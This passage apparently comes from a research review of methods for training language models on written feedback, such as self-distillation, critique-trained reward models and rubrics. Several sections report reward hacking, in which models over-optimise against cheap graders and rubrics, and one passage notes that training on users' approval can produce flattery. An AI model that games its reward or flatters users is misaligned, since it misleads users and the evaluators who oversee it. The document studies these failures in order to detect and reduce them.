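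One user simulated by Kleine Buening and colleagues was a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written. The model learned to produce such homework about as quickly as it learned to write the friendly comments the teacher wanted. The researchers acknowledge that SDPO alone cannot distinguish a benign reply from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Training on rewrites guided by users

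Users' complaints can also guide rewrites for preference pairs, much as CH-Wang and colleagues used highlighted passages. Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on such pairs with DPO and included a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations in each prompt. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored lower than the original, and also filtered out low-quality examples.

An AI judge compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations from 100 WildChat users, taking account of each user's history. Llama won 32.5 per cent of comparisons before training and 52.0 per cent afterwards. Ten people also compared the trained and untrained models, and preferred the trained one 72.6 per cent of the time.

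Users' feedback explains only part of this gain. When Llama wrote new answers without seeing the complaint or its first attempt, but was otherwise trained in the same way, its win rate was 46.3 per cent. It therefore achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement without the feedback. The difference was even smaller on AlpacaEval, where it scored 35.2 with the feedback and 34.7 without. The feedback helped most with personalisation when the prompt also included a summary of the user, raising the win rate from 54.6 to 62.5 per cent.

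Without filtering, the gain on the test with users' conversations shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5. The method therefore assumes that a complaint usually leads to a better answer and that a reward model can catch the exceptions. Any exceptions it misses stay in the training data. Some complaints may also not fit the answers they follow, because the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output.

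Jin and colleagues found a clearer capability gain in mathematics. Simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong, without explaining how to fix it. After training on rewrites of 10,000 faulty solutions, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. But human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so these simulated users were far more reliable than most real ones.

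### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

SDPO and the rewriting method both treat a reply as advice about how to improve an answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* treats it as a description of the answer that received it. During training, the prompt contains the feedback followed by the request, and the model learns to reproduce the answer that drew that feedback, whether good or bad. Later, the developer puts praise in the same place and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to earn it. The researchers call this a feedback-conditional policy. Its ideal form is

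probability of an answer given the feedback ∝ starting probability × probability that the answer earns that feedback

In an invented example, a model gives a weak answer 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent of the time. Users praise the weak answer in 5 per cent of cases and the good one in 80 per cent. Praised weak answers then make up 4.5 per cent of all responses and praised good answers 8 per cent, for a total of 12.5 per cent. A model asked for an answer that earns praise would therefore give the good one 64 per cent of the time (8 / 12.5).

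The researchers tested this on mathematics problems, with GPT-5-nano writing the feedback. The trained model solved 68.5 per cent of one set of problems when its prompt contained praise and 17.1 per cent when it contained harsh criticism. The original model had solved 63.8 per cent. Across five mathematics tests, the first round of training raised average accuracy from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent. Further rounds, in which the model answered with praise in its prompt and received new feedback, raised it to 38.7 per cent, about the same as reinforcement learning on GPT-5-nano's numerical scores.

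The idea depends on feedback that honestly reflects the quality of the answer. Not every comment has to be expert, since results were only 2.5 points lower with feedback in the style of a casual user than with a reviewer's. But real users seldom praise anything, so their conversations contain few examples of the answers a developer wants to request. The choice of praise also matters. When it included words such as "concise", the answers kept getting shorter from round to round, and the researchers had to remove praise about length. For the first round, they also picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, which requires knowing the right answer.

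An earlier version of the idea worked only with fixed labels. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024), a small model learned to write less toxic text when its prompt began with "nontoxic", and did better than a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. Free-form comments on summaries brought no improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote those comments, and its comments on the same summary sometimes contradicted each other. The later method may have succeeded because its critic was more consistent, or because mathematics problems have definite answers.

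### The hidden-reward argument

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user really values an answer. They assume first that users favour replies that are rewarding to send:

probability of a reply ∝ its usual probability × exp(reward of that reply to that answer)

They also assume that the model treats the reply as evidence in Bayes' rule:

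probability of an answer given the reply ∝ original probability × probability that the answer draws that reply

It follows that the score of a whole answer, averaged over the replies it would draw, is

average score = reward of the answer − log *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities of the replies add up to 1. Unlike the similar term in DPO, it depends on the answer as well as the prompt. It therefore doesn't cancel when two answers are compared, and it can eliminate the difference in reward between them.

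Suppose users can send only two replies, "Thanks" and "That's wrong", which are equally common overall. A good answer draws "Thanks" 90 per cent of the time, and a bad answer draws "That's wrong" 90 per cent of the time. Under the two assumptions, both answers have the same average score:

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

This is true no matter how much more the user values the good answer, because adding the same amount to the reward of every reply doesn't change the user's choice of reply. The average score measures how distinctive the replies to an answer are, and angry replies can be as distinctive as grateful ones.

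The second assumption also gives the wrong result for complaints. A user is more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after "YES, water is wet" than after a plain "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint is evidence that the model gave the long answer, so training would reinforce the long answer. The feedback-conditional policy follows the same rule, which is why criticism in its prompt leads to bad answers. SDPO can instead discourage the long answer because its prompt includes an instruction to use the message as guidance, and the model treats the complaint as a correction.

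The case for SDPO therefore rests on its experimental results and on how well the model interprets users' messages. If a user wrongly insists that 7 × 8 is 54, a model that still answers 56 after seeing the message will learn little from it, but one that switches to 54 will learn the mistake. This is one way that training on users' approval can produce flattery.

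## Estimating how much a model can gain from feedback

Programming is a good test of how much a model can gain by acting as its own teacher, because the error message from a crashed program is almost always accurate, while users can be mistaken about what is wrong with an answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) developed SDPO for programming tasks, and Kleine Buening and colleagues later applied it to conversations.

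### Gains over training on scores alone

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The model wrote several programs for each problem and ran them against tests. For a failed program, the self-teacher's prompt contained the error output, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem had passed, the prompt contained the passing program instead.

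The researchers compared SDPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses only the test results. In its simplest version, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and applies the result to every token in that attempt. If two of eight programs pass, each token gets +0.75 in those two and −0.25 in the other six. If all eight fail, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

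Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of the problems before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many programs. The model still did better than with GRPO when the researchers averaged the token scores into a single number for each program, so the content of the feedback helped even without token-by-token correction. Small models benefited less, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

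However, the final evaluation used the same 131 problems as training, with a larger set of tests, so a model could improve by learning solutions to those particular problems. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) repeated the comparison with new problems, and SDPO's advantage disappeared. The largest difference was with Olmo-3-7B, which ended 13.1 points lower after SDPO than after GRPO. With the Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps even on the training problems. The original result is good evidence that SDPO learns a fixed set of problems faster, but weak evidence that it improves coding ability in general. Hübotter and colleagues' experiments on science questions and tool use did have separate test questions. SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent on these and GRPO 66.6 per cent, with the model's own correct answers as the only feedback.

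In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used written critiques instead of error messages. Llama-3.1-8B answered a question, received a critique from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and answered again. Training then made the model more likely to give its good second answers on the first attempt, without a critique.

The size of each update was the second answer's reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Subtracting the average of the second answers, as GRPO normally would, fails when the critiques work well. If every second answer is right, each has a reward of 1 and the average is also 1, so the model learns nothing. If only a fifth of the first answers were right, subtracting their average instead leaves a signal of 0.8.

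Song and colleagues tried a second method, which trains the model to predict the critique in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly on its first attempt. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, and the last two rows are mathematics tests.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
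|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains over GRPO are very large on the puzzles, where training and test questions are alike, but only two to four points on mathematics. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had about thirty times as many parameters as the learner, and some of the gain may come from knowledge the larger model passed on in its comments. A model that had to rely on error messages or its own critiques might gain much less.

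### Measuring the gap before training

A developer can check how useful feedback is before training on it. The model attempts a set of problems, receives feedback, and attempts them again with the feedback in its prompt. The difference in accuracy is the starting gap between the student and the self-teacher.

He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, tested whether this gap predicts the gain from training. They gave the self-teacher six kinds of context on LiveCodeBench:

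- the original problem with nothing added, as a control
- general advice about algorithms and edge cases
- the error message from a failed attempt
- hints drawn from a correct solution
- the model's own program if it was correct, and otherwise the error message
- a correct program from another attempt, together with the error message

They trained models for 50 steps with each context and fitted a straight line to the results:

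gain in accuracy = intercept + slope × starting gap

For Qwen3-8B the intercept was −0.003 and the slope 1.492. If feedback in the prompt raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, the line predicts a gain of 14.6 points from training (−0.3 + 14.9). For Olmo-3-7B the intercept was 0.004 and the slope 0.663, so the same increase predicts a gain of 7.0 points. Both intercepts are near zero, so feedback that doesn't help in the prompt should add almost nothing through training.

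The researchers also trained four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with a correct program and the error message as context. The slope across these models was 1.51, close to the slope across different contexts. Each training run took about 20 hours, so a developer could save a lot of time by measuring several gaps first and training only with the most promising context. Predicting the size of the gain is harder, because the slope for a new model is unknown until someone has completed a few training runs with it.

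### Why the starting gap is not a ceiling

If the student starts at 30 per cent and the self-teacher at 40 per cent, the line for Qwen3-8B predicts that the student will finish at 44.6 per cent. The student can pass the self-teacher's starting score because the self-teacher also improves. In He and colleagues' experiments, the self-teacher's weights moved 1 per cent of the way towards the student's after each step. Hübotter and colleagues found that the self-teacher's accuracy rose during training and that the student passed the self-teacher's starting accuracy.

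Updated weights only partly explain the self-teacher's improvement. When Hübotter and colleagues kept its weights fixed, the student still reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.3 per cent when the self-teacher's weights slowly followed the student's. The fixed self-teacher presumably improved too, because the student kept solving new problems and its solutions went into the self-teacher's prompt. When the self-teacher used the student's latest weights at every step, training became unstable and accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent.

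Updating the self-teacher's weights can matter much more on other tasks. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to calculate in base 9, using a self-teacher with worked solutions in its prompt. The final student wrote 7 per cent of its calculations in base 9 when the self-teacher's weights were fixed, and 89 per cent when they followed the student's weights at a suitable rate. *LoOPSD* (2026) used a looped version of the model as the self-teacher. With Qwen3-1.7B, the final student beat the original teacher at all six limits on thinking length.

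A student can improve even when the starting gap is close to zero. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of 9 very hard programming problems, using the errors from its own failed attempts. Across their hard problems, the self-teacher almost never succeeded at the start. Within 2,750 attempts, the model in training found a solution to the very hard problems in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling without training. Even when feedback is too weak for the model to write a correct program in one step, it can still help the model fix one mistake at a time. A developer who rejected every context with no measurable gap would miss such gains.

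### How far to trust the prediction

He and colleagues report very strong correlations from very few points. For Olmo-3-7B, they report a correlation of 0.998 with a p-value of 0.043. A correlation that strong would have a p-value of about 0.04 with three points and about 0.002 with four, so the Olmo line was almost certainly fitted to three contexts. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so only the third point tests the fit.

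The researchers also checked the lines by leaving out one point at a time, fitting the rest and predicting the missing one. They report the same R-squared (the share of the variation that a line accounts for) for these predictions as for the original fits, 0.949 for Qwen3-8B and 0.996 for Olmo-3-7B. The R-squared for the predictions should be lower, because a least-squares line always predicts a missing point less accurately than it fits that point when included. With six points, the errors would typically be about one and a half times as large, giving an R-squared nearer 0.9 for Qwen3-8B. The published figures are therefore probably from the original fits and don't measure how well the lines predict missing points.

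Hübotter and colleagues also measured self-teachers before training, so their results allow a separate check. The table compares their gains after up to 60 steps with those that He and colleagues' line predicts for Qwen3-8B. All figures are percentage points above the model's original 27.9 per cent.

| Self-teacher's extra context | Starting gap | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 4.6 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
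| Correct program | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.7 |
| Correct program if there was one, otherwise error message | 14.6 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| The same, plus the original attempt | 11.4 | 16.7 | 16.6 |

Two predictions are within about a point, and the other two miss by 5 to 7 points in opposite directions. The second and third contexts have almost the same gap, but adding error messages increased the gain by nearly six points. The model has no correct program to show the self-teacher for problems it has never solved, but error messages still provide information about those problems.

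He and colleagues report experiments on one benchmark, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They left out their runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, which they considered inconclusive. They also built on Hübotter and colleagues' code and used the same problems, so the law probably describes improvement on training problems and may not hold for new ones. The exact slopes are also uncertain because the researchers used more random sampling to measure the gap than to measure the gain.

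Fifty steps is also a short run. *STEPS* (2026) tried more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a related method on mathematics. Answers became shorter and word choices more random within 150 to 200 steps, and accuracy fell. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO reduced a pretrained-only model's score to zero within 20 steps.

### Information the student will never have

Mathematics provides the clearest cases in which a model does much better with feedback in its prompt but gains little from training. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) gave the self-teacher a complete written solution to each problem. They then cut off the student's failed attempts partway through and had the model continue them. Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer in 37 per cent of these continuations on its own and 77 per cent with the solution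 in its prompt. Training raised its average score on three mathematics competitions by only 3.05 points, and Qwen3-8B's by 0.14 points.

A solution helps the self-teacher partly by giving away the answer, and the student can't learn to produce an answer that it has no way of working out. Suppose that, from the student's point of view, the answer is equally likely to be 3 or 7. The self-teacher sees the solution and always gives the right answer. The student minimizes its average loss by giving each answer half the time, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, however long it trains. Hossain and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest possible loss equals the amount of information about the solution that the self-teacher's next token reveals and the student can't infer. When they trained only on attempts that had reached the right answer, the gain for Qwen3-8B rose to about 3.2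 points.

Giving the self-teacher less information can work just as well. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared complete solutions with short hints and with the final answer alone. For models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the answer alone was within 0.2 points of the complete solution, and the best hints were about 1.5 points better. Overall, the gains were larger than those Hossain and colleagues report, partly because Tian and colleagues took the best of eight checkpoints on each test. They also measured how much each context changed the self-teacher's word probabilities before training. The complete solution changed them the most but did not give the best results with the two larger models, so this measure is a poor substitute for testing the trained model's accuracy.

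When the teacher is a separate model, its agreement with the student at the start of training may be more informative. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) reports that students came closer to their teacher's accuracy when the two models' 16 most likely next tokens overlapped more.

A self-teacher that knows the solution also has little reason to write "wait" or "hmm" and reconsider. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that students copy this confidence. It helps on problems like those in training but hurts on unfamiliar ones, where doubt can lead a model to correct a mistake. They observed performance drops of up to 40 per cent.

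### When moving towards a better teacher makes things worse

Even if the student could copy the self-teacher perfectly, it might get worse along the way. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this with an example of three possible answers. The last two columns of the table below show the student after one step of size 0.1 with each of two losses, calculated from their formulas.

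| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a KL step | After a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better on average because it gives the excellent answer much more often, although it also gives the bad answer more often. SDPO minimises the KL divergence, and an idealised step of this kind changes each probability by

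−step size × student's probability × (log(student / teacher) − KL divergence)

The student gives the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher does. The logarithm of that ratio is 2.2, far above the KL divergence of 0.77, so the answer's probability falls sharply. The excellent answer has the most favourable logarithm, but the formula multiplies by the student's own probability, which is low for that answer, so most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. In general, a small step of this kind raises the average reward only if the answers that the student gives more often than the teacher does tend to be the worse ones.

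The example concerns single steps. If the student kept training until it matched this fixed teacher, it would end with the teacher's reward of 0.325. The problem is more serious when training stops early or when the self-teacher's weights follow a student that is getting worse.

Agrawal and colleagues' repair, called DistIL, replaces the KL divergence with the cross-entropy:

loss = −sum over tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

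With this loss, an idealised step moves every probability the same fraction of the way towards the teacher's. In the table, each probability moves a tenth of the way, and so does the average reward, which rises from 0.275 to 0.280. The proof assumes very small steps, a student that can represent the change, and a fixed set of partial answers for comparing the two models. In real training, the student starts to write different partial answers, and the practical version of DistIL uses a different kind of step, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

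DistIL corrects a second weakness of SDPO, which compares the student and the teacher at each token but ignores how an early token leads to later disagreements. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the two models disagree only after a first choice of *a*, while the reward is for choosing *b*. SDPO's update leaves the probability of *b* at 1/3. An update that accounts for later disagreement makes *a* less likely and raises the probability of *b* to 2/5. This proves that SDPO's update can be worse, but the result depends on which choice is rewarded. If the task had rewarded *a*, the update that accounts for later disagreement would have lowered the average reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

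In practice, DistIL brings modest gains. On LiveCodeBench, following Hübotter and colleagues' evaluation procedure, Qwen3-8B solved 48.2 per cent of problems with DistIL, 46.7 per cent with SDPO and 40.5 per cent with GRPO. On held-out science questions, the averages were 76.1 per cent with DistIL, 73.0 with SDPO and 71.1 with GRPO. DistIL's clearest advantage over GRPO came from training on 738 mathematics problems chosen for being extremely hard for the model. GRPO had no successful attempts to learn from, so it did not change the model. DistIL, with written solutions in the self-teacher's prompt, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME25 competition from 50.3 to 55.3 per cent, while the model scored 49.6 per cent with SDPO.

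### Feedback from an agent's surroundings

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, receive feedback after every action, such as a customer's record or a message that a booking failed. This feedback describes what happened but seldom explains what the agent should have done. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SDPO on simulated customer service for a shop, counting a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate only from 35.7 to 36.8 per cent, while GRPO, which used rewards for completed tasks, reached 39.1 per cent.

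SDPO did worse when its self-teacher also received the correct outcome and information on whether the agent had succeeded. The rate fell to 30.6 per cent, below that of the untrained model.

Guo and colleagues then trained the model to predict the result of each action as well as to learn from it, much as Song and colleagues had done with critiques. This raised the success rate to 43.2 per cent without any rewards. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, training it only to predict results reduced the success rate from 27.2 to 20.1 per cent, but combining prediction with self-distillation raised it to 38.7 per cent.

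The researchers also measured the gap between student and self-teacher in the smaller model after training. Without prediction, the student scored 29.4 per cent and the self-teacher 30.1 per cent, so seeing the result of an action barely helped. With prediction, the self-teacher reached 46.7 per cent. A small gap can mean that the model can't yet use the feedback well, which training can change. But a larger gap did not guarantee a better student. Giving prediction less weight produced a self-teacher that scored 49.1 per cent and a student that scored 36.5 per cent.

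## Training a reward model on a small number of expert critiques

Programs and customer-service tools give feedback on every attempt at almost no cost. Useful feedback on a short story or a research plan has to come from an expert, who might judge a few thousand pieces of work but not the hundred thousand or more a model writes during training. Developers can use a cheaper grader, but a model that trains against one for long enough will over-optimise, meaning that it raises its score without improving its work. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether a limited number of expert critiques could keep a cheaper grader reliable.

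### Alternating between a cheap grader and an expert

Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train the model with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, which comes from the cheap grader.
2. Stop when the expert reward starts to fall.
3. Have the expert critique and score a fresh sample of the model's latest answers.
4. Use the critiques to improve the cheap grader, then resume training.

The sample has to be fresh because the model's answers change during training. A grader trained only on the model's early stories may badly misjudge later ones.

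The reward model started as a copy of the language model being trained. It read an answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a score. A stronger language model served as the expert.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics, with 500 prompts for training and 150 for evaluation. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a detailed critique of each story and scored it from 0 to 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Writing better plans is a capability gain, even though the plans are about safety. There were about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. Claude Opus 4.5 critiqued the plans and scored them on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher.

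To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert reward by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They measured every other method against those gains:

performance gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (score after direct training on expert scores − starting score)

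A method that added 13.7 points to the stories' score would therefore recover 35 per cent of the gap. This measure comes from research in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. In that research, including Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the gap starts at the weak model's score, so its percentages aren't comparable with these.

The simplest baseline was an untuned grader with the same instructions as the expert. Training on its scores recovered 8 per cent of the gap for stories and 39 per cent for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. Even these gains needed some help from the expert, who checked the model every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the last version before it declined. The researchers also tried prompt optimisation, which used the expert's critiques to rewrite the task prompt. Using hundreds to thousands of critiques, this recovered nothing for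 stories and 25 per cent for plans.

### Measuring how well the two graders agree

The training method is a close relative of GRPO, so what matters is an answer's advantage, meaning its score minus the average score for answers to the same prompt. A grader that is 15 points too generous to every story gives the same advantages as an accurate one, so Ye and Benton compared advantages:

advantage correlation = average over prompts of [mean of (expert advantage × proxy advantage) / (standard deviation of expert advantages × standard deviation of proxy advantages)]

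Suppose the expert scores four stories on one topic 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the proxy grader scores them 60, 70, 65 and 85. Subtracting each grader's mean score gives expert advantages of −15, −5, 5 and 15 and proxy advantages of −10, 0, −5 and 15. The mean of their products is 87.5 and the standard deviations are about 11.2 and 9.4, so the correlation is 0.84. The proxy grader scores every story too high and ranks the two middle stories in the wrong order, but it agrees with the expert on which stories are best and worst.

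The correlation matters because of what happens in a small training step. If each step changes an answer's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, then

change in expert reward ≈ step size × average of (expert advantage × proxy advantage)

If the average is positive, training on the proxy should also raise the expert reward, at least at first. Measuring the correlation precisely takes about a thousand expert scores.

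### Rewriting the grader's instructions

Changing the cheap grader's prompt is the least expensive way to improve it. In the rubric version, the model used as the expert compared its own gradings of 10 answers with the cheap grader's, then wrote detailed scoring instructions to bring the cheap grader's scores closer to its own. Rubrics written from the same critiques varied considerably in quality, so for stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 at a time, measured how well each one's scores correlated with the expert's on 800 graded stories, and averaged the scores from the best three. The expert checked 100 new samples after every 50 training steps, and training continued until the expert reward fell by more than one standard deviation.

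For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35 per cent of the gap with about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training. Only about 40 of those samples were used to write the rubrics, over four rounds. Most of the rest were used to choose between rubrics or detect over-optimisation, which in principle requires a score but no critique. Almost all the improvement came in the first round. In later rounds, the cheap grader soon gave the stories close to full marks, so its scores could do little to separate good stories from bad.

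For plans, rubrics recovered about 35 per cent with 30 times fewer samples than direct training, compared with 39 per cent for the untuned grader. The difference is less than one point on the expert's scale, so it doesn't show that rubrics did harm, but they had no visible benefit either. The researchers suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit grading instructions.

Giving the grader five complete examples of the expert's grading mostly failed. Some of these prompts had a high correlation at the start, but the model over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. Separate examples for each story topic did recover about 35 per cent of the gap with around 5,000 expert samples. The expert reward later dropped sharply, though, when the stories became extremely long and switched languages. Neither separate examples nor separate rubrics helped with plans.

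Experiments with other rubrics suggest why rubrics stop helping. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had three much stronger models check the grader's decisions. Of the criteria newly credited as met, all three rejected 39 per cent at the first check and 65 per cent by the end. With a stronger grader, the share rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied the required content.

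A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. When the three judges used the rubrics, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. This problem may be milder with Ye and Benton's rubrics because they were meant to reproduce an expert's overall judgement.

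Varying the rubric during training helps somewhat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge score its answers to new questions. That score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent, and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions. The peak scores changed much less, so the technique is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

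### Fine-tuning the grader on critiques

Ye and Benton had much more success when they trained the grader to write the expert's whole response: the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. They updated the grader at fixed intervals, without waiting for signs of over-optimisation.

| Version | Expert samples at the start | Training steps between updates | Expert samples per update | Gap recovered |
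|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

On the story task, each training step used 64 new stories, so the reward model scored 32,000 stories in the 500 steps between updates. In the ultra-light version, the expert then critiqued only 1,500. The researchers attribute the lower results of the two lighter versions mainly to unstable training in later rounds. They kept the same training settings throughout for a fair comparison, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

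The initial batch has to be large because a little fine-tuning makes the grader worse. Its correlation with the expert first dropped below the untuned grader's and recovered only with more samples and repeated passes over them. The ultra-light version was trained for nine passes over its data, and the other versions for stories were trained for three.

Ye and Benton report that, for stories, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with a third as many expert samples as direct training, and 80 per cent of it with as few as a twentieth. The figures for rubrics imply that direct training used about 150,000 samples, so fine-tuning would have needed roughly 50,000 to recover the whole gap and as few as 7,500 to recover 80 per cent. At 20 minutes each, 7,500 critiques would take a human expert 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. For plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with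 a tenth as many samples as direct training.

An expert who can explain what is wrong with a story but struggles to score it may still be able to train a useful grader. In another version, the cheap grader had the expert's critique in its prompt and wrote its own grading, including a score. The researchers discarded gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to produce the remaining ones without the critique in its prompt. With the ultra-light amount of data, this self-distillation recovered about 80 per cent of the gap, whether or not the original prompt also contained the expert's score.

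Scores without critiques worked much less well. The researchers added an output to the grader that predicted the expert's score directly, and gave it as much data as the heavy version. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the model over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time.

The scores-only grader in this comparison lost both the expert's explanations and the chance to reason before scoring. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides some evidence on which loss mattered more. It trained Qwen3 graders to choose between two stories, using labels but no critiques. Some answered immediately, while others reasoned first and received a reward for the right choice. The graders that reasoned agreed more often with a larger reference judge on existing stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, models trained against the graders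 that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from that judge.

Reasoning alone therefore doesn't make a grader harder to exploit, which strengthens the case that the content of the expert's critiques helped. The evidence is indirect, because the two types of grader also had different training methods. The reference judge answered immediately and may have been biased towards graders that did the same. When another model compared the best stories from two of the settings, those from training with immediate answers won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

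### Predicting and detecting over-optimisation

With the untuned grader, the expert reward began to fall within a few hundred steps, but the exact point varied even between runs that differed only in random seed. Ye and Benton found the damage hard to reverse, so they used many expert samples for regular checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculates how likely it would have been to write them without it:

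gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as though it had the rubric. In each of four training runs, the gap correlated with the three strong judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score, by contrast, peaked at or near the end of every run. The check requires a written rubric and can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

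The advantage correlation predicts what will happen during training less reliably. In later rounds with rubrics, the expert reward sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton's small-step estimates predicted gains almost throughout, even while the reward was falling. They suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent, invented or overlong text, lower the expert reward faster than ordinary improvements raise it.

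The correlation can also fail to reveal faults that are still rare. Suppose one story in a thousand has a type of ending that the grader greatly overrates. A sample of 800 stories might not include one with that ending, but if the ending becomes twice as common with each round of training, about half the stories will have it after nine rounds.

The correlation is more useful for choosing between graders built in the same way than between different types of grader. Rubrics with a higher initial correlation usually led to better results, but the model quickly over-optimised against some example-based prompts that had high correlations. Even among versions of one grader, the most accurate may not be the best to train with. Raychev and colleagues found that a grader with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better model than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

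How long a grader keeps agreeing with the expert during training may matter more than how closely it agrees at the start. Ye and Benton trained a new copy of the original model with each of three fine-tuned graders, taken from successive rounds. All three graders correlated similarly with the expert on stories close to the original model's, but after several hundred training steps, the second and third agreed with the expert more than the first did. Training with the second or third grader recovered the whole gap, but training with the first did not.

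### When a model plays the expert

Opus 4.1 both critiqued the stories and evaluated the final results, as Opus 4.5 did for plans. If Opus 4.1 overrates a stylistic habit, a model that learns the habit will appear to improve. Such gains can be misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained models did well on the criteria used in training but badly when the same judges assessed overall quality. Having human readers evaluate Ye and Benton's stories would be a much stronger test.

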